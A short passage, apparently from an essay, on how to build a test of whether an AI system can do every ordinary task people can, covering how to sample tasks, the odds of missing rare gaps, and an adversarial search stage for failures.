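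Building the pool of tasks would be hard. There is no list of everything people can do, so the group would have to gather tasks another way, perhaps by asking a random sample of adults to write down the small problems they solved during a week. The closest existing test, *Humanity's First Exam*, covers a wide range of easy questions, but the original ones were chosen partly because a failure would be surprising.

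A random sample will also usually miss rare gaps. If a system can't do one ordinary task in 1,000, a test of 200 tasks has only an 18% chance of including one it can't do. A claim that a system can do *everything* people typically can would therefore still need Legg's second stage, in which a team searches for failures. Because a team with a few months to search could find some task that would disqualify any given person, it should have to show that the failure persists over repeated attempts and in other formats, and that nearly all of a new group of adults can do the task.
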